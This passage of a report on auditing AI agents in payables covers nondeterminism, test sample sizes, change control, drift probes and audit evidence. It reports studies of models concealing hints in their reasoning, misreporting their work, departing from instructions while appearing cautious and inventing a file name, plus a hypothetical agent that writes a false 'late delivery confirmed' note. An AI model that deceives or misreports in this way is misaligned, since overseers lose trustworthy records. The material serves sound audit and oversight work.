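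A model can give different outputs for the same input even when random sampling is turned off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to batching, in which a provider's servers process several customers' requests together. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is.

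These differences are tiny, but they can change which word scores highest, and the rest of the text then differs too. Thinking Machines sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began identically, until 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

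Developer updates, changed data sources and stored corrections can also change an agent's answers. The table lists what the invented company could do about each source of variation.

| Source of variation | Possible effect in payables | Can the company remove it? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | The agent accepts a delivery note on one run and questions it on the next | Only with a model that accepts temperature 0 | Fewer models to choose from |
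| Batched computation | The same, even at temperature 0 | Yes, by running an open-weight model on its own servers with suitable software | Slower processing and perhaps a weaker model |
| Developer updates | Freight charges move to another account | Partly, by fixing the version | A forced change when the provider retires it |
| Changed data sources | A new contract in the files changes the payment terms the agent finds | Not in live work, where data should change; a frozen copy works for tests | Upkeep of the copy |
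| Accumulated memory | Approvals for one trucking firm spread to others | Yes, by switching memory off | Staff repeat their corrections |

Few companies that rent a leading model can remove the first two causes of variation. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested seven commercial models through two access routes each, for 14 deployments in total. Eight deployments rejected temperature 0, and four accepted the setting but ignored it, according to the provider's documentation. The other two both ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which still changed its verdict on 4 of 70 requests through one route. Turning down the models' reasoning made verdicts less stable in seven of the eight deployments that allowed it.

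Running an open-weight model removes more variation. Suzuki got byte-identical output from Gemma 4 31B in all 700 runs over two days. With the software that made this possible, a run with several simultaneous requests took 18% longer. In the earlier test by Thinking Machines, similar software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. But 34 of 776 verdicts changed on another type of graphics processor, so a company would have to treat its hardware as part of the agent's configuration. Suzuki's employer built the system, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the results.

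An accurate agent may cost more than a fast one. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on finding exact figures in scanned US Treasury records. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 37.1% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 64.8%.

Even perfect repeatability wouldn't justify testing the control just once, because it supports only the premise that the control behaves the same way over time. A deterministic model always gives the same answer for the same invoice, but it might read one supplier's faint 8 correctly and another's as a 6. An auditor can't sort invoices into kinds that the model is sure to treat alike, so one correct answer shows little about how it will handle other invoices.

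### How consistent agents are on financial work

In an early study of the problem, *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025), IBM researchers ran five models 16 times on each of three tasks: answering questions about banks' SEC filings, writing client summaries and writing database queries. At temperature 0, two models with seven or eight billion parameters produced identical output every time. GPT-OSS-120B, with 120 billion, did so 12.5% of the time.

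They concluded that only small models suit regulated work that needs reproducible results, and blamed the large models' architecture. Other evidence suggests the cause is how a model is served. The 235-billion-parameter model in the Feynman test became fully repeatable once the serving software changed. With that kind of software switched off, the full output of Suzuki's 31-billion-parameter model varied on 58 of 70 requests. A company that chose a small model for its consistency might be giving up accuracy unnecessarily.

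A payables department cares mainly whether the agent pays or holds an invoice, not whether its wording is identical each time. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented cases, half of them compliance alerts and half faulty financial data. On average, about 95% of Terra's runs and 94% of Sonnet's reached the most common decision for the case. But the full sequence of tool calls, including the lookups and their results, agreed in only 52% of Terra's runs and 45% of Sonnet's.

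In one case Sonnet used the same four tools in the same order and escalated the problem on all three runs. On two runs, its search of the history of earlier fixes found a record of 50 similar cases, but on the other it used a different search term and found nothing. A payables agent might similarly hold the 48-carton invoice on every run but find the warehouse's delivery note on only some of them. An auditor who looked only at the agent's decisions would call it consistent.

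The results varied much less when the agent had less freedom. Two small models running locally had to use the same four tools on every case in a reconciliation task. Over eight runs, each model repeated its decision and its full sequence of calls exactly, apart from one case that Khatchadourian excluded because of formatting errors. Dividing payables work into fixed steps therefore has the second benefit of giving the agent less room to vary.

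Consistency figures depend on how many times someone ran the test. *Replayable Financial Agents*, an earlier paper by Khatchadourian (2026), gives the arithmetic for an agent that reaches one decision 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. A vendor could therefore make an agent look more consistent by running the test fewer times.

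An agent's overall results can also stay stable while its individual decisions change. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports that two identical GPT-5.4 runs sorting 1,131 research records had similar overall scores but disagreed on 94 records (8.3%). Similarly, a payables agent could make about 50 errors every month, but rerunning the same month could produce errors on different invoices.

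### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose an agent handles 2% of invoices wrongly. It will pass a single test 98% of the time. If an auditor tests n invoices, and the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be confident at level C that the error rate is below p, the auditor needs enough clean tests to push that chance down to 1 − C. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

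The table uses 95% confidence.

| Clean tests in a row | Error rates they rule out | Wrong invoices a month at that rate | Chance that an agent with 2% errors passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95% | 9,500 | 98% |
| 25 | Above about 11% | About 1,130 | 60% |
| 59 | Above 5% | 500 | 30% |
| 299 | Above 1% | 100 | 0.2% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% | 10 | Almost none |

Auditors commonly test a sample of 25. If the payables agent got 11% of invoices wrong, it would still pass all 25 tests about one time in 20. Its errors would affect about $5.5 million of payments a month, more than the company's materiality threshold for the whole year.

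Auditors don't rely on one sample, because a supervisor's review and the monthly reconciliations may catch what the first control misses. The PCAOB also notes that an auditor needs enough evidence for an opinion on internal control as a whole, not on each control. A sample of 25 is therefore reasonable as one piece of evidence among several, but this defense is weaker where an agent has taken over the other checks too.

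The company can calculate how many tests it needs from its materiality threshold. Errors of $4 million in $600 million of invoices amount to an error rate of 0.67%, assuming every error costs the full value of an average invoice, all errors run in the same direction, and nobody catches them. Ruling out a higher rate takes 448 tests with no errors. This number is cautious because a wrong invoice is often wrong by only part of its value.

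The required error rate is within reach. In *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, succeeded on 99.3% of invoice reconciliation tests. Its 0.7% failure rate is just above the company's limit, but it would still pass a 25-invoice sample about 84% of the time.

AS 2201 says that a control can be effective even if it sometimes deviates, so an error in the sample doesn't have to mean the control has failed. One error in 473 tests rules out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, as would 299 tests with no errors.

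### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula assumes that each test is an independent draw from the invoices that matter. Running the same invoices again doesn't satisfy this, because an agent tends to get the same tasks right or wrong each time. If every attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 in *TreasuryQA Bench* had an independent 64.8% chance of success, it would have solved about 27% of the tasks on all three attempts. It solved 45.7%. Tambi and colleagues also found that in 72 of 700 pairings of an agent with a task, the agent gave the same wrong number all three times.

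Running 59 invoices 50 times each is much closer to 59 tests than to 2,950. Because the repeats measure only the agent's consistency, testing its accuracy further requires new invoices. Running an agent three times and holding an invoice when the answers differ, as Khatchadourian and Franco suggest for high-stakes decisions, therefore catches only errors that vary between runs.

The auditor has to draw the sample at random from all invoices. If all 59 come from one week in April, a supplier that bills only in December can't appear. The case library the company used to qualify the agent before launch can't be used to estimate the error rate either, because it deliberately overrepresents hard cases. Random samples can also miss rare but dangerous cases. If ten invoices a month carry a changed bank account, a sample of 299 from one month will contain none of them about 74% of the time. The company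 has to test such cases separately.

The formula also assumes that the agent does not change. A clerk who rechecks 100 invoices each month tests 1,200 in a year. If all are correct, the company can rule out an error rate above 0.25%. But if the model changes at the end of June, each version has only 600 tests, and the company can rule out only rates above 0.5%. If the model changes every quarter, each version has 300 tests, and the company can rule out only rates above 1%, which is not enough to show that the rate is within the 0.67% it can accept. The company can therefore change the model at midyear but not every quarter, unless it tests more invoices after each change.

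### The advantage over a clerk

An agent makes large samples affordable. The *TreasuryQA Bench* evaluation cost $3,218 in model fees for 2,100 attempts, or about $1.53 each. At that price, 2,995 tests would cost about $4,600, and matching an invoice is probably less work for an agent than the benchmark's searches through decades of scanned records. A clerk would need about 250 hours at five minutes per invoice, and would probably realize they were being tested.

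Somebody still has to establish the right answers, which takes about the same 250 hours the first time. After that, the company can rerun the set overnight whenever something changes, while a new clerk would need another 250 hours. No company could check a clerk's work this thoroughly, so there can be stronger evidence that an agent with a good record in such tests is reliable than there was for the person it replaced.

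### Fixed versions and change control

A company that can't benchmark an agent can still try to keep it from changing, and retest it when it does change. Applied to an agent, COSO's principle 11, on general controls over technology, requires the company to record and approve each configuration change. Under principle 9, the company assesses changes that could significantly affect internal control, and Uniqus Consultech includes changes the company did not initiate.

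Not every change calls for a full retest. If finance raises the tolerance for quantity mismatches from $250 to $500, the rule-based program needs only a few tests of that rule, but a new model version for the reading agent could affect every invoice. Uniqus Consultech suggests asking whether the model's behavior is integral to how a key control prevents or detects misstatements. If it is, the versions before and after the change are separate controls, and the new one must run long enough for the auditor to test it. The auditor may also need to test the old one for the audit of the financial statements.

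The rule-based program repeats the match, so changing the reading model doesn't change that control. Nothing repeats the choice of account, so changing the model creates a new control over that choice, which needs a new sample.

Fixing the model version prevents planned updates but doesn't guarantee the same behavior. Suzuki found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in all five runs within each of two days, but one or two of its 70 verdicts, depending on the access route, changed between the days even though the model's identifier didn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 cited different evidence for its verdicts on 11 of 70 requests through Anthropic's service and on one through Amazon's. The record of an agent's configuration should therefore include the access route as well as the model's name.

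Unannounced changes seem to be fairly common. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a hosted model) every hour for more than four months. At the six providers where likely changes were most frequent, they detected 0.8 to 2.2 per endpoint per year. The method doesn't show whether a change was to the model, the software or the hardware.

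### Probes against a baseline

Rerunning a fixed set of cases regularly, as Uniqus Consultech advises, can reveal such changes. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for comparing two versions of a system:

D = the share of test cases on which the two versions reach different outcomes

An outcome is a category such as pay, hold or escalate. A D above zero isn't a failure, since the new version may be better, but it identifies cases that someone should inspect. D misses changes within a category. If both versions pay the invoice but the new one posts it to the wrong account, D doesn't change, so *RADE* also checks correctness. *RADE* adds fresh cases to the fixed set as well.

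An agent whose outputs vary has a D above zero even when compared with itself, so the company needs to measure that baseline first. Suppose it runs the unchanged agent twice on 300 stored invoices and gets 12 different decisions. If 15 differ a month later, chance is a good explanation, but 27 would be hard to explain by chance, and somebody should investigate. A change that affects 1% of invoices would add only about three differences, too few to distinguish from chance. Probes of this size catch large shifts in behavior but miss small ones, including some that a careful thief might want.

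Frequent probes also raise false alarms. A nightly test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 18 a year, and staff would soon stop reading them. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) deals with this by accumulating evidence across runs instead of judging each run separately.

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes to a model, which works when the provider returns the probabilities that the model assigned to its possible next words. The method repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and compares the average probabilities with earlier ones. In tests on small open-weight models, it could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for a check based on a standard set of exam questions. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large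 gateway to hosted models, return these probabilities.

The alarm detects that something changed but doesn't measure how the agent handles invoices, so it makes sense as a trigger for further testing. The company could run the cheap check every hour, test the agent on the 300 stored invoices when the alarm sounds, and repeat the full qualification if those results have shifted. It should also run the stored invoices about once a week even without an alarm, because the alarm can't detect a new contract in the agent's files.

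### Tolerance ranges

COSO suggests using tolerances instead of pass or fail. These could mean a margin on each answer or a limit on how often answers are wrong, and the two have very different effects.

Accepting answers within a margin of error is dangerous in accounting. In one *TreasuryQA Bench* task, the correct figure was $6,679,298,407.45, but in 16 of 30 attempts agents misread a faint 8 as a 6 and gave an answer $2,000 too low. A 1% margin would have accepted every wrong answer on this task.

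Khatchadourian and Franco use a 5% margin for totals from a database and relate it to materiality. On the invented company's $600 million of invoices, 5% is $30 million, more than seven times the materiality threshold. Accounts payable doesn't need such a margin, because a program can check the amounts exactly.

A limit on the error rate suits steps that need judgment, such as choosing an account. The company might accept an error rate of up to 0.3%, investigate between 0.3% and 0.67%, and send all coding to clerks above 0.67%. Uniqus Consultech recommends such bands for monitoring and warns that no single rate proves that a control is effective. An agent could stay at 0.2% all year while making all its errors on one supplier, so somebody should examine the errors as well as count them.

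Some errors are unacceptable at any rate, such as paying a supplier's money into a stranger's account. Testing can't establish a rate of zero, since even 2,995 clean tests leave room for one error in 1,000. The company has to rule out these errors through permissions, by having the payment program use only the bank account on file. That program follows a fixed rule, so the auditor can test it once.

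## Agent records and explanations as audit evidence

Test results show how often an agent handles invoices correctly, but not what happened to a particular invoice that the agent paid in March and somebody disputes in November. For that, an auditor needs records made at the time. An agent produces plenty of them, including fluent explanations of its own reasons, but the auditor has to judge them by PCAOB rules written for documents and people.

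### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, requires an auditor's evidence to be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency measures quantity, and the auditor needs more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is better. Appropriateness measures quality, which means relevance and reliability. A bank statement is reliable evidence that $4,800 left the account, but it is irrelevant to whether 48 cartons arrived.

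An auditor can't make up for poor-quality evidence by collecting more of the same type. If the agent's memo about the cartons is unreliable, nine more memos from the agent don't fix the problem.

The standard gives general rules on the reliability of evidence. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence that auditors obtain themselves is more reliable than evidence they get indirectly, and originals are more reliable than scans. A company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.

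Before using information the company produced, the auditor has to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep it so. The auditor also has to decide whether it is detailed enough. Suppose the company gives the auditor a list of the mismatched invoices the agent cleared in March. If the list omits 20 of them, no sample from it can reveal a problem with those 20. The auditor could compare the number of invoices on the list with a count from the payment system.

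In 2024 the PCAOB added a rule for information that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor electronically, such as a supplier's PDF invoice. Because the company could have altered the information, the auditor has to understand where it came from and how the company received, kept and processed it. The auditor then tests either the information, for modifications by the company, or the controls over it. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) gives the example of an auditor who compares purchase order data in a company's system with the customer's original. Changing a date from European to US format does no harm, but changing a quantity might.

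The rule covers fiscal years that begin on or after December 15, 2025, so it first applies to calendar-year companies in their 2026 audits. Auditors asked how much testing it requires, and the PCAOB (2025) responded with a policy statement on when it will not treat the lack of a separate test as a violation.

The PCAOB wrote the 2024 amendments for auditors' data analysis and did not address matters specific to AI. The rule still fits the payables agent closely, because an agent that turns PDFs into data fields is part of how the company processes outside information. If it "corrects" 48 cartons to 46, the company has modified the supplier's document. An auditor who receives only the data fields can't see the change, so the company should keep every PDF exactly as it arrived.

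### What a walkthrough assumes

In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents and systems as the staff. At each important step, the auditor asks the person who performs it what the procedure requires and how they carry it out. The PCAOB wants these questions to go beyond that transaction. For example, a clerk explaining how she cleared an invoice may mention that credit notes follow a different route, which the auditor hadn't known.

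An auditor who asks a clerk about her work assumes that she remembers what she did, or at least what she usually does, and that she will mostly tell the truth, partly because lying is risky. SEC Rule 13b2-2 forbids directors and officers from making materially false statements to an auditor, and forbids anyone acting under their direction from misleading one. A clerk who lies on her own initiative could still lose her job, and a colleague might contradict her.

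The PCAOB has limited trust in these assumptions. It ranks tests of controls by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from inquiry (the least) through observation and inspection of documents to re-performance (the most).

Inquiry provides even weaker evidence with an agent than with a person. Unless the company has given it a memory, an agent questioned in November does not remember what it did in March. It reads the records it is given and writes an account that fits them. It also faces no consequences for a false answer, and the agents in *AgentDecept* sometimes misreported work they had just done.

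An auditor can test how an agent would handle a different invoice, which is hard to do with a clerk. A clerk who is asked "What would you do if the warehouse count were lower?" gives an opinion. With an agent, the auditor can give a test copy an invoice with a lower warehouse count and see what it does. This is much better evidence, as long as the copy has the same configuration. Questions about purpose and policy should go to the people who set up the agent and to the accounts-payable manager, who, unlike the agent, remember what happened and have something to lose.

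### Four kinds of output

An agent's work leaves four kinds of output, which the table ranks from most to least reliable.

| Output | Example | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System logs made outside the agent | The mail server records an email to the warehouse at 10:02 | What happened, and when | They don't show why |
| The agent's own records | A note on the invoice: "late delivery confirmed" | The reason the agent gave at the time | The agent may have written something false |
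| Reasoning text | What the model wrote before it decided to pay | Leads on what influenced the decision | It can leave out the real cause |
| Explanations given later | The agent's answer to an auditor in November | Ideas about what to check | The agent reconstructs them afterwards |

System logs are the first source of evidence because software other than the agent writes them as events occur. If the agent can write to a log, that log is no more reliable than the agent's own notes. *From Features to Actions* (2026) points out that an agent's explanation has to cover its whole sequence of actions and tool calls, which logs record. Logs are still the company's own information, so the auditor has to test them. Uniqus Consultech wants management to control their completeness, accuracy, retention, access, clock settings and resistance to tampering. Clock settings matter because a mail server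 that runs ten minutes fast could make it look as though the agent paid before it asked for approval.

The agent's own records rank second because they are specific enough to check. For example, an auditor can compare a note that the warehouse confirmed a delivery with the mail server's log. Reasoning text is harder to check, since most of it concerns matters that no other system records. An explanation given months later is one step further removed from the decision.

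The second- and third-ranked kinds of evidence swap places when an auditor wants to know why the agent acted as it did, because a model's reasoning text often mentions an influence that its final answer leaves out.

### Does the stated reasoning match the cause?

Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

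Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge the hints they use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that concealed the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that admitted it, so the length of an explanation is not evidence of its honesty. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

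Young repeated the design on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model explain the gap. A second grading method applied to Young's data gave 82.6% overall, so these rates are all approximate.

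Models acknowledged some types of hint far more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints that came from a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9% of hints that cited a Stanford professor, and 35.5% of hints that they had chosen the same answer before. In payables, the closest equivalents to the last two are a manager's remark that a supplier is fine and a history of similar approvals. An agent may be least likely to mention these ordinary influences.

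A keyword search also found that about 87.5% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A company that keeps only the agent's final note on each invoice would therefore lose much of the evidence about the agent's reasons.

Models can also build their reasoning backwards from the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of its internal workings showed that it picked an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4, but its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. Models also make mistakes in their written steps and correct them without saying so, so a right answer can follow from wrong written reasoning.

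*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work that found reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model depends on it to solve the task, and other work in which models kept reasoning long after settling on an answer. An agent's reasoning text about a tangled contract may therefore deserve more trust than its text about a simple choice to pay or hold.

Reasoning can also look responsible while the model departs from its instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) told models to work faithfully from sources and classified their reasoning on sources it calls opposing. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's traces, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. A reader who didn't know the instruction would take this for sensible caution. A payables agent might reason that a two-carton mismatch is trivial and that prompt payment keeps a good supplier. An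 auditor has to read that reasoning alongside the prompt, which told the agent to hold every mismatch.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, defend explanations on different grounds. They reason that a good explanation should help somebody predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then predicted each model's decision on a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. If A is the share of correct predictions, then

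gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

If predictions improve from 70% to 79% correct, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30% of the possible improvement. Explanations from the 18 models produced gains of 11% to 37%. They helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the four men.

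An agent's explanation is therefore useful evidence, but nobody can tell from the text whether it is misleading. Reasoning that admits a problem is worth acting on, but failing to mention one is weak evidence that there was none. Suppose a manager's remark improperly sways the agent on 30 of a month's 300 mismatched invoices. At Young's average rate, the agent's reasoning would leave out the remark on nine of the 30, and at the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 22 or 23.

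Editing the input and running the model again is a better way to find the cause of an answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this method in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In one case, Gemma 3 misread what a short program did in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed two of the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2. Three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't improve predictions of which edits would matter.

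In one of their cases, a model invented a file name instead of reporting that the file was missing, because its instructions allowed "NO other text" in the response. A payables agent told to return only a delivery note number might likewise invent one if the note is missing.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model can identify the causes of its own behavior better than an outsider can. They trained two small models to predict their own behavior and each other's, and neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. This seems to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' result, and earlier studies also disagree. Timing may account for some of the disagreement, because Mayne's models explained a decision while making it, whereas Karvonen's answered questions about an existing transcript, as an agent would in November.

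### When the agent writes the memo about its own work

At month-end, someone reconciles the accounts-payable balance in the ledger with the list of unpaid invoices and writes a memo explaining any difference. Suppose one agent does both. The ledger shows $32.6 million, the list shows $32.0 million, and the agent attributes the $600,000 difference to invoices still in transit. The controller finds the memo convincing and signs.

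Uniqus Consultech calls this the self-review problem. The memo isn't independent evidence, because it rests on the same reading of the same data as the reconciliation. If the agent recorded a batch of invoices twice, the memo will explain the resulting difference as fluently as it would a legitimate one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a fluent but unfaithful explanation can mislead more than no explanation. The controller's signature doesn't help much either. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body for audit firms, advises that a sign-off alone provides little or no evidence that a review worked. It wants auditors to look at how the reviewer investigated differences (CAQ 2019).

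The first remedy is independent recalculation. A fixed program starts from last month's verified balance of $30.0 million, adds the $50.0 million of invoices received and subtracts the $48.0 million that the bank reports as paid. The result is $32.0 million, so the ledger balance is $600,000 too high. The calculation helps because its inputs come from the mail server and the bank. If the program took all its figures from the agent's postings, it would repeat the agent's mistake.

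Reviewers cannot recalculate an exact answer to some questions, such as how much the company owes for legal work it has not yet been billed for. For significant judgments like these, Uniqus recommends that reviewers record an expectation before they read the agent's rationale, and sometimes redo the work entirely. A controller who knows that the law firm usually bills $80,000 a month, and that a lawsuit began two weeks ago, might write down $120,000. If the agent proposes $45,000, she has a reason to check the engagement letter. If she had read the agent's well-argued memo first, $45,000 might have seemed about right.

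If a reviewer records an estimate before reading the agent's memo, the auditor has evidence that a person thought about the matter independently. Software can enforce this order by hiding the memo until the reviewer saves an estimate. At ten minutes each, estimates for the 20 or so judgments a month that could matter take a little over three hours, but the practice would take too long for the 10,000 invoices. A reviewer can still copy last month's figure, so Uniqus also wants somebody to redo a sample of approvals from time to time.

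### The file for one disputed payment

Principle 13 of the COSO framework calls on organizations to use relevant, quality information to support internal control. For generative AI, COSO takes this to mean keeping prompts, inputs, outputs, source references, model and configuration versions, and any confidence scores, to the extent that the control requires an explanation.

Suppose the invented company's agent can clear mismatches and make payments, as first set up. In March it paid $4,800 for 48 cartons, although the warehouse had recorded 46. In November the auditor selects the payment for testing, and the warehouse supervisor says the other two cartons never arrived. The company's file contains the following.

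| Item | Source | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Original invoice PDF | Mail server | 48 cartons, $4,800 |
| Order and receiving record, with all changes | Purchasing and warehouse systems | 48 ordered, 46 received, no later correction |
| Emails about the mismatch | Mail server | The agent asked the warehouse and got no reply; the supplier then sent a delivery note for two cartons |
| The agent's note | Accounting system | "Late delivery confirmed by warehouse" |
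| Reasoning text | Saved on the day | Past shortages from this supplier were late deliveries |
| Configuration | Change log | Model version, prompt, limits and tools in use that day |
| Payment | Bank statement | $4,800 left the account |

The agent's note contradicts the mail server's log. AS 1105 requires an auditor to resolve such an inconsistency and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. The log is more reliable because the agent can't edit it. The delivery note came from outside the company, which usually makes evidence more reliable, but the supplier had an interest in being paid. The auditor would conclude that no reliable evidence supports paying for the two cartons.

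The reasoning text suggests that the agent relied on the supplier's history. The company can test this by giving the agent the invoice 30 times with the history and 30 times without it. If the agent usually pays when it has the history and usually holds the invoice when it doesn't, the history probably drove the decision.

The company can recover $200 by asking for a credit note, but it has more to gain from finding out how often this happened. Uniqus suggests that a company should be able to tell which records a given version affected. If the same version cleared about 300 mismatches a month for four months, the company has about 1,200 to check. A search of the mail logs can identify those in which the warehouse never replied.

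An ordinary invoice that matches on every field needs a much thinner file. Even at two megabytes per invoice, 120,000 invoices a year would fill only about 240 gigabytes. The difficulty is saving the material when the invoice is processed, because a model provider may delete its copy of the prompts and reasoning long before anyone disputes a payment. Uniqus argues that evidence should accumulate as the workflow runs, because if somebody has to compile it for the auditor, the process isn't documenting itself.

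A company should keep an agent's records for at least as long as anyone may question the financial statements they support. PCAOB rules require auditors to keep their working papers for seven years, which is a reasonable guide for the company. Privacy law may require it to remove personal details sooner. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must also be able to follow those working papers. A company could test its own files the same way by giving one to an internal auditor who has never seen the agent work.

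### When the model no longer exists

If the provider withdraws the March version of the model in September, nobody can run the invoice through it again in November. The auditor can still decide whether the payment was right by redoing the match from the saved invoice, order and receiving record. This is re-performance, which means carrying out the control independently, and it doesn't require a model. The auditor can also estimate the old version's error rate from a random sample of its recorded decisions, just as they could from live tests.

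The company does lose the ability to experiment. It can't remove the supplier's history to see whether the agent would have held the invoice, or find out whether the agent would have accepted the same delivery note for 20 missing cartons instead of two. The successor's answers to these questions are evidence about the successor. (Even the old version might have answered differently on a second run, so a rerun could never have proved what happened in March.)

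Any experiments therefore need to happen before the withdrawal. With several months' notice, the company could run 300 saved mismatches through the old version three times each, some with altered details, and keep the results. At the *TreasuryQA Bench* evaluation's cost of $1.53 per attempt, this would come to about $1,400.

If the company kept too little evidence, the auditor can still reach an opinion in other ways. Testing the new version may be enough for the year-end opinion on internal control. For the opinion on the financial statements, the auditor can stop relying on the old control and test the payments themselves, for example by asking suppliers to confirm amounts directly. If the old version ran from January through August, the population to test is about $400 million in payments.

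A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep the model, but it would also have to keep the serving software and a frozen copy of the data the agent searched, and record the hardware.

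## Monitoring and the reporting of wrongdoing

A warehouse supervisor told an auditor in November that two cartons had never arrived. She could have said so in March, but she didn't know that the company had paid for them, and nobody asked her. Principle 16 of the COSO framework addresses such gaps by calling on organizations to evaluate whether their controls are present and working.

Ongoing evaluations are part of everyday work, such as a supervisor comparing each week's payments with the budget. Separate evaluations happen periodically, for example when internal auditors redo a month's approvals. COSO's points of focus call for knowledgeable, objective evaluators and a mix of ongoing and separate evaluations that reflects how fast the business changes.

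Few people have both the knowledge and the objectivity to monitor a payables agent. The accounts-payable manager knows the work but helped choose the agent's limits, so she isn't objective about them. An internal auditor is objective but may not know how a prompt edit could change what gets paid.

### Habits that no procedure mentions

Companies learn about many of their failures from people who had no duty to look for them. A clerk remarks that a supplier bills only in round numbers, a treasury employee wonders why a new supplier shares an address with a manager, or someone refuses to backdate an entry and complains about it at lunch. In 84% of the cases ACFE studied, the fraudster had shown at least one behavioral warning sign, such as refusing to take vacations.

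Some controls depend on people noticing what a coworker has done wrong. When a company makes a clerk take two weeks off, a stand-in handles the clerk's invoices and may find something odd. Organizations with mandatory vacations or job rotation had a median fraud loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 at the others, though they may also have had better controls in general. An agent doesn't take vacations, but the company could send the agent's invoices to clerks for a week each quarter and compare what they put on hold with what the agent usually does.

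### Tips

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE study. Internal audit, the next most common method, found 15%, management review 13%, and automated transaction monitoring about 3%. The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered and investigated, so it can't show what each method missed. About half of the organizations did not monitor their data proactively. Automated monitoring caught frauds after a median of seven months, compared with 12 for tips.

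Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Employees' tips therefore exposed nearly a quarter of all the frauds.

Under principle 14, which covers internal communication, companies should provide a separate channel, such as a hotline, for concerns that staff can't safely raise with their boss. Organizations with formal reporting channels had a median fraud loss of $100,000 and found frauds after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without.

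US law supports the reporting channel. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committee of a listed company to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, including confidential, anonymous ones from employees. Section 806 protects employees of public companies from retaliation for reporting what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money collected to people whose information leads to large penalties.

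All of these rules assume that a person has noticed the problem and is deciding whether to speak up.

### When agents replace the colleagues

Once an agent handles the invoices, suppliers become a larger share of the people who might complain about a payment. They complain when the company pays too little or too late. A packaging firm has no reason to report that it was paid for two cartons it never delivered, and an invented supplier will never report anything. The remaining tips would mostly concern errors that hurt suppliers, while fraud usually hurts the company.

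Uniqus Consultech notes that the ways of committing fraud through payables existed before agents. Besides changing the speed and volume, agents removed the "person in the middle who might notice".

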